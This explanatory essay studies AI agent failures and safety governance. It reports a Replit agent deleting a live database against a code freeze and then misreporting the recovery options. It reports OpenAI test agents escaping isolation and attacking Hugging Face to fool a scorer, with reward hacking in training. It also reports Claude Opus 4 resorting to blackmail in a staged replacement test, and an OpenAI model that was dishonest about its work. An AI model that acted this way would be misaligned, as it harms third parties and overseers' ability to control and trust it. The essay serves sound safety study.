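Replit's coding agent writes and runs programs from instructions in plain English. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs the software business community SaaStr, was using it on a project when it deleted the project's live database. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes a working system. SFist (2025) reports that he had also told the agent always to show him proposed changes before making them.

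It then told Lemkin that Replit's rollback function could not restore the data. According to Fortune (2025), Lemkin recovered the data himself and suspected that the agent either had made up its answer or did not know what recovery options existed. He made the case public by posting screenshots on 18 July. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion two days later.

In an account quoted by Tom's Hardware, the agent wrote that it had violated explicit instructions and "panicked instead of thinking". The first claim fits the other evidence, but the second is almost worthless as an explanation of why the agent deleted the database. A language model generates such an account after the event, in the same way as any other text, and "I panicked" is a typical human explanation for such a mistake.

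The posts also don't establish whether this was misalignment or incompetence, in the sense that OpenAI's researchers used for Codex. The agent may have been able to obey the freeze but failed to, or it may have lost track of the instruction after a long session. One could find out by replaying the session many times, with and without a reminder of the freeze just before the deletion.

The fault in the safeguards is clearer. Lemkin's instruction was plain, but nothing enforced it. Masad wrote that an agent working in development had deleted data from production, and that this "should never be possible". Replit then began automatically separating development and production databases, and built a mode in which the agent can plan changes but not make them.

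### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% ran on Sol itself, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

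The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent must exploit a specific flaw in a piece of software to obtain a secret string called a flag. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards so that it could measure everything the models could do.

About 1,200 agents found a way to leave one another messages on an internal service and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, in which they ran their own code on its servers and obtained passwords and some private data.

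The agents' attack on Hugging Face could not have raised their scores. Within hours of making contact, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, and OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how they had found it. But the agents had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check whether they had found the flag in the intended way. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, while OpenAI puts more emphasis on their search for solutions.

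The agents were wrong about the scorer, but they do not seem to have misunderstood what OpenAI wanted. One wrote in its reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. When another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first treated this as authorisation and carried on. Some agents refused to take part, but over 90% of the 533 that were active on the message board while the attack was growing quickly joined it. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents that joined recognised at the time that the attack was out of scope.

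These agents disregarded OpenAI's intentions while finding previously unknown security flaws and dividing up the labour among hundreds of participants. They were not superintelligent, and they sometimes got in one another's way, but the fault left most of their skill intact. This bears on the argument from competence, according to which any fault serious enough to make an AI disregard its makers' intentions would also spoil its other work.

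OpenAI had several chances to notice earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July, agents overloaded the internal service until it failed. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed the tests on 7 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems, but OpenAI did not connect the breach to its own agents until 20 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warning signs.

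### Where the fault lay in the Hugging Face case

Part of the fault lay in the test. In its technical report, OpenAI states that no model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

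Some of this difference may arise because agents with unsolvable tasks work longer and so have more time to find the board. Either way, OpenAI had given its agents tasks they could not complete properly and no good way to stop.

The test may also have been a worse measure of capability than it appeared. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the intended flaw. If that applies to the tasks OpenAI used, at least 269 of the 898 could not be solved as intended, yet models had produced the correct flag on all but 198. On at least 71 tasks, then, some model must have got the flag another way, and a scorer that checked only the flag would have given it full credit.

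OpenAI found that training had contributed too, by rewarding some of the habits that later caused the trouble. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to access the original, copied it and earned a high reward. Attempts to probe the surrounding system became more common over one training run. OpenAI also thinks that the agents' unauthorised communication grew out of exercises in which it had trained them to work together using an approved tool. Both explanations are plausible, but they rest only on OpenAI's evidence, because its agreement with Wijk and colleagues did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

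OpenAI had systems for monitoring its models' written reasoning but did not run them on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This may be true, but OpenAI improved its monitoring methods with the incident in mind, so the monitors should do well on this case.

OpenAI also reports that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. A hundredfold reduction would still leave about 7 of the 700 attackers, and it took only one agent to find the Hugging Face passwords and share them with the rest. But the agents recruited one another, so an attack with only a few willing participants might never have started.

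The outside investigation is valuable but limited. It took six days on OpenAI's premises. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word-pieces long, so they had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. Sol had taken part in the attack, and they found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. They did not catch it lying, but say they might not have noticed if it had. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though Wijk and colleagues say that, apart from the removals marked in the text, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

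### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In the fourth case, the developer found the fault before release. OpenAI had described GPT-6 Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, meaning the actions it has permission to take. OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026. On 28 September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within that scope in internal tests.

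Testing caught the problem in this case, and OpenAI evidently understood the model's permitted scope well enough to recognise when the model exceeded it. By elimination, the fault was probably in the training, but the cause could be anything from the choice of examples to a loophole in a reward.

"Not reliably" also covers a wide range of failure rates. A model that oversteps once in ten tasks is unreliable, and so is one that oversteps once in 10,000 if it carries out a million tasks a day. The case does show that an improvement in one model may not carry over to the next, so developers have to test each new model, but it is much weaker evidence of how badly GPT-6.1 Astra behaved.

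### Whether these were ordinary engineering failures

One could read these cases as having little to do with AI. Engineers have long assumed that any program or employee may do the wrong thing, so they separate test systems from live ones, give each user only the access they need, and investigate alarms. On this reading, Lemkin lost his database because Replit had skipped a standard precaution, and Hugging Face was harmed because OpenAI didn't respond properly to its own alerts. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) takes roughly this view of the Hugging Face case.

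It fits the Replit case best. Separating the databases would have protected the live data whatever was wrong with the agent, and it required no advance in AI. But an agent that respected the freeze would also have left the data alone. Both faults were necessary for the loss, so which one we call "the" cause depends partly on which is easier to fix. For Replit, that was clearly the databases. However, separating them doesn't make the agent follow instructions, and its next mistake could be somewhere it needs access.

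This interpretation is about half right for the Hugging Face attack. Better monitoring and a quicker response would probably have prevented the attack or cut it short. But OpenAI had taken the standard precaution of isolating the agents, and says it had tested the isolation. The agents escaped by finding previously unknown flaws. A less capable model with the same bad tendencies would probably not have escaped, so precautions that are adequate for one model may not be adequate for a more capable one.

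This reading helps least with GPT-4o, because the harm was in the answers themselves and a chatbot has to be able to answer. OpenAI could have released the update more slowly or given its testers more say, which would have been good practice for any product. But someone would still have had to realise that a rise in user approval might be a bad sign.

### What a collection of cases leaves out

A single case can show that a failure is possible. The Hugging Face case shows that a model skilled enough to coordinate a complicated attack can still depart from its task. Cases can also reveal causes that developers had not thought to test for, such as a combination of reward changes that are each harmless alone. They can't give a failure rate, because nobody writes a report when an agent works as intended.

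Even the Hugging Face case, which has unusually full records, has no single obvious failure rate. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 attackers were between 0.7% and 3.5% of the total. Among the agents active on the message board at the height of the attack, over 90% took part. The first rate describes what happened to agents given these tasks, and the second describes what happened once they had met the others. The 700 attackers also shared a model, a set of tasks and a stream of messages urging them on, so for many purposes they count as one failure rather than 700 separate pieces of evidence.

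Larger collections have a similar problem. METR has collected 44 cases in which leading companies' agents went against what their users wanted, escaped from a test environment or fabricated results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. That is good evidence that Hugging Face was not a freak event, although OpenAI calls it an outlier that depended on a rare combination of circumstances. But the number of known incidents depends on three things:

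known incidents ≈ N × p × r

where N is the number of tasks that agents carry out, p is the share that go wrong in this way, and r is the share of those failures that come to light. If N is 10 million and half of the failures come to light, 44 incidents imply a rate of about 9 in a million. If only 1% come to light, the rate is 50 times as high.

The value of r also varies with the kind of failure. Because hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT, many could notice the flattery within days. Lemkin was unlikely to overlook a missing database. But if an agent leaves an awkward result out of a report, the omission may never become a case, and a developer that finds a fault in testing can often fix it without telling anyone. Published incidents are therefore likely to overstate the share of failures that are sudden and obvious.

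Investigators could learn more from a single case if they could run the models involved and study their training data, and METR wants outside experts to be able to do so. They could then repeat an episode with one thing changed, such as by removing the impossible tasks or the message board, and see whether the agents still went wrong. Wijk and colleagues could not do this with the model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had cut off access to it, even for its own researchers.

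## What the distinction means for safety-focused research organisations

Wijk and colleagues could study the agents that attacked Hugging Face only on OpenAI's terms, because nobody else had the model. An organisation that wants to make AI safe might therefore decide to build powerful models of its own. Building them would give its researchers real systems to study and show that it is a capable developer, but not that the models work as intended. It might also push competitors to move faster. An organisation that builds nothing, though, may spend years on a theory that doesn't fit the systems other people build.

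### SIAI, OpenCog and the demand for proof

SIAI's founders set it up in 2000 to build a self-improving AI, which they expected to do enormous good. Within a few years, Yudkowsky became convinced that such a machine would be disastrous unless its designers got its goals right first, and the institute turned to the theory of Friendly AI.

SIAI did help to start one attempt to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. In 2008, it and Ben Goertzel's company, Novamente, provided the first money for OpenCog, an open-source AGI project. Goertzel became director of research at SIAI, though by his own account OpenCog was the only research he directed there. SIAI's involvement weakened after Michael Vassar replaced Tyler Emerson as its leader. SIAI decided that OpenCog no longer fitted its focus, and Goertzel gave up the title but stayed on as an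 adviser.

He explained his disagreement in a 2010 essay that IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, also published. He called the view he rejected SIAI's "Scary Idea". It holds that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a provably safe design, or something close to one, will very probably bring about the end of the human race. Goertzel could not find a clear argument for this anywhere, so he put one together from what SIAI's supporters had told him:

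1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people.
2. Human values are fragile, so an AI with roughly human values could soon come to have little respect for ours.
3. Once an AI reaches a certain level, it will probably improve itself very fast, and people will be unable to stop it.
4. Such a jump will probably turn out badly unless it starts from a provably friendly design.

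Goertzel found the claim about random minds reasonably plausible but was much less convinced by the rest. Human values have changed throughout history, and he thought they were fairly robust. He thought a sudden jump was possible, but he did not expect one until an AI had very obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent person, and he expected progress to that level to be gradual.

He also doubted that anyone could meet the demand for proof. A proof about a program applies to a physical computer only under assumptions about physics, and physicists revise their theories. "Friendliness" is too vague to state as a mathematical goal. He had sketched a design called GOLEM that he thought might be provably safe, but it would need an impossible amount of computing power. He suspected that any AGI able to run on realistic hardware would be unpredictable to some degree.

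Goertzel wanted researchers to build early systems instead, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, and study their ethics as well as their abilities. Experiments and theory would develop together. Humanity could then decide, knowing much more, whether to build a superhuman AI, pause, or create an "AGI Nanny" to guard against dangerous technology.

Events have mostly supported Goertzel's view on method. The experiments on concealed aims and reward hacking all came from studying early systems, and nobody could have done them with theory alone. But he expected this work to produce a solid theory of AI ethics before people chose the next step, and developers have taken many further steps without one.

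### The diamond machine

In 2015, MIRI (formerly SIAI) set out its own case for putting theory first. It agreed that trial and error had produced many useful AI systems and that any future system would need extensive testing. But it thought testing alone would not be enough for a machine more intelligent than people, because a powerful search can reach its goal by a route nobody expected, as the search that produced Bird and Layzell's radio circuits did. MIRI thought designers would also need to understand how the machine searches and why it should find only satisfactory solutions.

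To choose its research problems, MIRI asked what people still could not do if the task were far easier. Its main example is a computer the size of Jupiter, connected to the internet and to robotic factories, whose only goal is to make as much diamond as possible. Diamond is defined exactly (carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms), and the machine may get the carbon by any means. MIRI argued that programmers would still not know what program to write, even with ample computing power and no need to specify human values.

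Safety-focused research organisations would know what program to write if they only wanted a high score. If an indestructible box displayed pictures, asked questions about them and marked the answers, a program with unlimited computing power could treat every possible computer program, up to some length, as a theory of how the box works. It would discard the theories that conflict with its observations, give more weight to the simpler ones that remain, and choose the answers they predict will earn the best marks. It needs only a predicted score from each theory, so it never has to examine the theory's internal workings.

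If the box can be opened and altered, the same method goes wrong, because the plan with the highest predicted score is then very likely to be one that makes the box always give full marks.

Nothing in the world supplies a reward signal for diamond. A supervisor could press a reward button whenever the machine seems to be doing well, but the machine would then be optimising for button presses. To optimise for diamond, it would have to find the carbon atoms in its own predictions and count the ones with the right bonds. Nobody knew how to write a program that builds a model of the world in which it can find such things. The program would also have to keep identifying diamond after it discovered that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons and revised its model.

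MIRI compared this with the history of chess. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game. In 1950, Claude Shannon explained how a computer could play it perfectly by searching through every possible continuation. No real computer can do that, and it took over four decades after Shannon's paper for a program to beat the world champion. But chess programmers in between knew what they were trying to approximate. In MIRI's view, someone who can't solve a problem even with unlimited computing power is probably missing an important idea, and isn't ready to build a practical version.

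Language models are consistent with the diamond argument, even though developers built them without solving the diamond problem. Predicting the next word of a text has an exact score, so it is one of the tasks that MIRI said people already knew how to do in principle. Developers have since become extremely good at it in practice, but they still can't inspect a model, find its goal (if it has one) and check that the goal refers to the right thing in the world. The diamond argument is therefore still a fairly good description of what is missing. It is less convincing as a research plan, because a theory of ideal reasoning might not apply to the machines that people actually build.

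### A funder's doubts and MIRI's change of course

Daniel Dewey, who led technical AI safety work at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, raised this doubt in 2017 when assessing what MIRI called "highly reliable agent design". This was MIRI's attempt to describe, completely and in a principled way, how an agent should reason and make decisions. Dewey agreed with MIRI that existing theories were unsatisfactory and that some plausible design mistakes would be catastrophic.

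But he gave only about a 25% chance that the work would apply to real advanced systems. He knew of no case in which anyone had used a complete mathematical description of this kind to predict, explain or fix a problem in a working AI. The research also had few strong advocates among AI researchers. Given these two doubts, he estimated about a 20% chance that it would significantly help people build aligned AI, even if it matured and researchers did little other alignment work.

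Dewey thought it about 75% likely that other research was more promising than MIRI's, especially training AI to reason in ways that match human examples or win human approval. If that succeeded, MIRI's theory would have little to add, so he halved his estimate of its chance of being very useful, to about 10%. He still favoured supporting MIRI at roughly its existing size, because hardly anyone else was doing this work and he thought a 10% chance justified some funding.

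Soares replied for MIRI that he didn't expect AGI code to be free of bugs or literally proven safe. This is a weaker position than the one Goertzel had attacked. Soares also thought that a serious design flaw would most likely stop the system from working. The next most likely result was an obviously misaligned system that its developers could not fix in a reasonable time.

The critics who argued from competence could agree with the first of these predictions. But Soares also worried about early decisions that look small but are hard to undo. For example, in the early 1970s, the C programming language marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and decades later this was still a major source of security flaws.

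Dewey turned out to be right that advanced AI would look like the machine learning of his day, and MIRI's leaders later became pessimistic about their own research too. In the discussion below Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (2022), Bensinger wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares felt their past alignment research had failed. As he understood it, they thought the work had produced results too slowly, given how soon they expected AGI. MIRI had originally planned to build smarter-than-human AI itself. In January 2024, it announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research and press for an international halt to work on such systems.

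### What kind of organisation could build it

Yudkowsky wrote his essay in 2017, five years before MIRI published it. It asks what an organisation would have to be like before anyone should want it to build AGI. He lists six dimensions:

- trustworthy command, so that the people in charge have good intentions and real control
- research closure, the ability to keep dangerous results from spreading
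- operational security strong enough to stop theft
- a commitment to the common good
- an alignment mindset, which includes seeing that most of the work of building an AGI is aligning it
- enough money, staff and computing power

A summary of MIRI's strategy from the same year adds two conditions. The project would need a large enough lead over its competitors to spend time on safety, and its developers would have to understand the system well enough to explain which problem each part is working on and why the parts are safe together. MIRI did not believe any existing project met its conditions. It also advised giving the system only the minimum capability needed to end the period of greatest danger, since every further ability would make alignment harder.

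Releasing the world's best model is good evidence of an organisation's resources, and perhaps of its lead, but weak evidence about everything else in the list. A well-funded laboratory with poor security and a careless attitude to alignment might build the same model sooner.

Research closure is hard to combine with outside checks, because keeping work secret leaves less for independent experts to examine as well as less for competitors to copy. People outside a secretive organisation have to trust its command and its mindset without seeing much evidence of either.

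### The case for building

Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, decided to build advanced AI systems itself. Its 2023 statement, Core Views on AI Safety, argues that many of the most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human level, so researchers need such systems to study them. Some safety methods also work only on large models. For example, a model can't usefully criticise its own answers until it is capable enough to identify what is wrong with them.

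Anthropic admitted in the statement that it didn't know how hard the problem would be. If it turned out to be easy, the main risks would be misuse and similar harms. If it turned out to be practically impossible, Anthropic's job would be to collect the evidence and raise the alarm. It also separated research on training models to be helpful, honest and harmless from research on whether the training had worked. An organisation that takes the difference between capability and design correctness seriously needs both, because without the second it can't find out that the training has failed.

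OpenAI has relied more on learning from systems in use. In 2023, it argued that releasing weaker systems first would give people more than one chance to get AGI right. By 2025, it had stopped treating AGI as a single moment, and said that the way to make the next system safe was to learn from the current one. This approach works best for failures that are small and easy to see. ChatGPT's users noticed the flattery in GPT-4o within days, but they could not have noticed a fault that the model showed only when nobody was checking.

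Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy launched in June 2024, promised to avoid commercial pressure by making no product except a safe superintelligence. It planned to advance capability as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. The launch statement did not explain how to measure whether safety was ahead. Capability has benchmarks, and without something comparable for safety, a laboratory could sincerely believe that safety was ahead when it was not.

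Later research gives some support to Anthropic's argument. MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment on cheating relied on Anthropic's model and training environments, which outside researchers did not have. But much of the other work on planted faults used Llama 3.3, which anyone can download, and METR tests leading models without building any. Safety researchers need access to capable models, but they do not necessarily have to build them. The laboratories could fairly answer that a company can withdraw access at any time, and that the public models may lack the faults that matter most.

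### Capability presented as safety

Critics say that these laboratories mostly produce capability and call it safety progress. Their usual example is training on human feedback, which researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere developed partly to align AI with what people want. It also made ChatGPT pleasant enough for hundreds of millions of people to use. The laboratories reply that capability and safety can't be cleanly separated, since a model that follows instructions is both more useful and safer than one that doesn't. They add that a safety method can't protect people if nobody wants to use it.

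Both sides have a point, so it helps to compare a laboratory with a company interested only in sales. Such a company would certainly have trained its chatbot to follow instructions, but it probably would not have paid for a search for concealed aims or delayed a good model because of the results. By this standard, the best evidence that a laboratory puts safety first is what it gives up. *Safetywashing* draws a similar distinction by calling for research goals that are separable from general progress. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports one such sacrifice: OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Sacrifices like this show that a laboratory is trying, but they don't show that the resulting model works as intended.

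*Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI* is by a physicist who used to work at a firm whose engineers built equipment that could not be allowed to fail, such as guidance systems for nuclear missiles. The essay partly accepts the complaint that AI safety has neglected this kind of engineering, but directs it at OpenAI and the other groups racing to build AGI rather than at the people who worry about extinction.

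There is some evidence that the race has affected testing. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, which carries reporting by The New York Times, reports that two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The employees said the executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. An OpenAI spokesman said the company takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them, but acknowledged that it needs to move faster on security. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee and critic, blamed poor security and sloppy training at OpenAI, but said other AI companies were not much better.

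thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, makes a broader point about competition. He thinks that even if developers solved alignment, competitors would keep giving their AI systems more autonomy and authority, because whoever did so would gain an advantage. If so, a laboratory can be right about its own system and still contribute to a result that it didn't want.

### Thresholds for capability

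Under their safety policies, the leading companies use capability mainly to decide when they need other evidence. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities. A model reaches the High threshold if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and the Critical threshold if it could create unprecedented ones. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and a Critical model also needs them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions.

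A lack of capability is good evidence that a system won't cause a particular harm, provided the model performed as well as it could in the test. If a model can't break into a well-defended network, the developer doesn't need to know whether it would try. Once the model has the capability, the test results no longer offer reassurance, and the developer has to rely on the model's aims or safeguards.

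But a threshold can also delay the search for that other evidence. OpenAI did not conclude until 7 August 2026 that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. When its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the framework's rule about safeguards during development therefore did not yet apply to them. The 2025 update also listed sandbagging and undermining safeguards only as research areas, not as capabilities that trigger requirements.

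Anthropic's 2025 policy likewise tied its main requirement for alignment evidence to capability. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes the requirement, which is to develop an "affirmative case" that identifies the most pressing risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them to an acceptable level. An affirmative case has to give positive reasons to think that the risk is low, so the company could not just report that its tests had found no problem.

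An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that all the policies it compared set conditions for halting development if a company's safeguards were not good enough. The policies included only an intention to explore outside oversight. Companies can change the halting conditions they set for themselves, as Anthropic did in 2026.

New laws have begun to require some of this. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice. The framework says that OpenAI's risk assessments cover released models, but that they cover models used internally only in some cases, where a model might get around oversight. Practices during training and testing, where the Hugging Face attack began, depend more on what each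 company decides.

### Separate findings on alignment

System cards now usually report alignment results separately from capability results. Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 is an early example. Anthropic could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons, so it applied stronger safeguards. In a separate alignment assessment, it reported that the model had often resorted to blackmail in a staged test where an engineer was about to replace it. An outside evaluator, Apollo Research, found so much deception in an early version that it advised Anthropic not to release that version. Anthropic said later training had largely fixed the problem.

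Apollo's advice did not depend on whether the model was good at its work. But Anthropic was free to ignore that advice, and it chose which version of the model Apollo saw.

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is a clearer case of an alignment result outweighing capability. As thezvi reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told The Wall Street Journal that the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra at being honest about what it had and hadn't done, and at asking permission before going ahead with tasks or using outside tools.

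OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision as a normal part of business, because the model would not have been good for users. This resembles the view that safety is part of building a good product. That view held for these faults, since customers don't want an agent that lies about its work. Relying on it gives less protection against faults that customers like, as many seem to have liked GPT-4o's flattery, or that harm other people.

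### How a safety case works

Since August 2026, OpenAI has also asked for alignment evidence before it trains a model further. According to Help Net Security, the company said it would keep its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered "more evidence of alignment". OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argues that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run", and that this documentation should ideally amount to a safety case.

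Makers of safety-critical systems have long used safety cases, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). In a safety case, the developer must argue from evidence that a system is acceptably safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

The usual way to build one is to start with a main claim, break it down into smaller claims that together would make it true, and give evidence for each. Suppose a company wants to train a coding agent on ten million tasks. Its main claim is that the agent is unlikely to damage any computer outside the test environment. That could happen only if the agent tries to get out, the barriers fail, and the monitors don't stop it in time:

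P(damage) = P(tries) × P(gets out, if it tries) × P(not stopped, if it gets out)

The company offers evidence for each part, and a reviewer looks for weaknesses.

| Claim | Evidence | Reviewer's objection |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tries to get out in one task in 10,000. | It tried 10 times in 100,000 earlier tasks. | Those tasks were solvable. It may try ten times as often when a task is impossible. |
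| One attempt in 1,000 succeeds. | The company had its strongest model attack the barriers. | It attacked alone, and agents in training might help one another. |
| The monitors miss 5% of escapes. | They caught 95 of 100 staged escapes. | An agent clever enough to get out may also be better at hiding, so they may miss half. |

On the company's figures, the probability of damage is 0.0001 × 0.001 × 0.05, or five in a billion, for each task. Over ten million tasks, the company should expect 0.05 incidents, or roughly a 5% chance of having one. If the reviewer is right about impossible tasks and the monitors, the expected number is 100 times as high, or five incidents, even before allowing for agents that help one another.

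The company may be able to answer these objections by removing the impossible tasks or testing the monitors against better-hidden escapes. If it can't, it shouldn't start the run. Without the safety case, the company might have known only that its agent had never caused damage, and nobody would have seen how much that record depended on the choice of earlier tasks.

The calculation doesn't include how well the agent writes code. Greater capability mostly weakens the safety case, because a more skilful agent is more likely to get past the barriers and monitors. The company would therefore need a new safety case for its next model, even if the old case was sound.

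OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody planned. People who write a safety case for a language model don't understand the model as well as engineers understand a reactor, so they have to fill many gaps with test results, which have the usual limits.

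OpenAI's guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommends removing tasks that reward cheating, tracking whether a model recognises tests, and blocking progress if it recognises them too often. Automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, because training might then reward reasoning that looks innocent and make the monitors that read it much less useful. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models inside or outside the company.

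### Who checks the case

The team that wants to start a training run is badly placed to judge its own safety case. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese account of OpenAI's guidelines, describes several checks. Someone from outside the training team looks for flaws in the case, estimates the risk separately and writes a dissent report, to which the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. The board's Safety and Security Committee can see the case, and auditors get enough access to check whether it is sound.

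If staff discover something that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, they must be ready to pause every affected run. After a serious incident, researchers should look for the cause by changing parts of the training and checking whether the behaviour still appears. OpenAI should publish what they find. That would fill a gap in the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, which did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

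thezvi thought that the plan would put OpenAI "miles ahead" of current practice if it fully carried it out, although he didn't know whether that would be enough. The individual vetoes are probably its best feature, since a single doubtful reviewer can stop a run without having to persuade the others. But all the people with a veto work for OpenAI, and they may come under the same pressure to release models on time as everyone else.

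A dispute in October 2026 showed how much internal checks depend on the employer. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom, Jasmine Wang, had co-led its safety-case programme. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly and to work with outside experts as they had before. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI replied that an investigation found the researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that the decision was not about raising safety concerns.

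An outsider can't tell from these statements which account is right. Either way, colleagues who are unsure what is allowed may write more cautious dissent reports, so reviewers whose jobs don't depend on OpenAI would help. The company said in the same reply that it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors.

By November, safety cases were part of OpenAI's normal process. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before release. During training, the company relies heavily on isolation and monitoring because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". It trains its frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. As models gain access to more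 of the world, safety depends more on alignment, so the evidence for alignment needs to be strongest just before release.

The same post makes internal bodies mainly responsible for checking. OpenAI's decisions "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group, under the oversight of the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI also disclosed that it had halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after an agent got around its network restrictions on 20 September. It said it can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop command.

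Laboratories have started to discuss common rules, partly so that the careful ones don't fall behind. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. Around the start of December 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models pass each agreed level of capability. At the first level, they would mainly have to show that they can still monitor their models.

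To set the levels, OpenAI favours perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th word before seeing it, and N is the number of words. A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and better models have lower perplexity. Perplexity measures only capability, since a model can predict text very well whatever its goals are. It is acceptable for deciding *when* a company must produce a safety case, as long as nobody treats a low perplexity as part of the case.

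Even for that purpose, perplexity has problems. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that it is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published figures on its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

Altman and Brockman also argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if it became much more capable than people can understand. On this view, good evidence of alignment alone would not justify unlimited capability, and society should decide how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. They leave open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would play.
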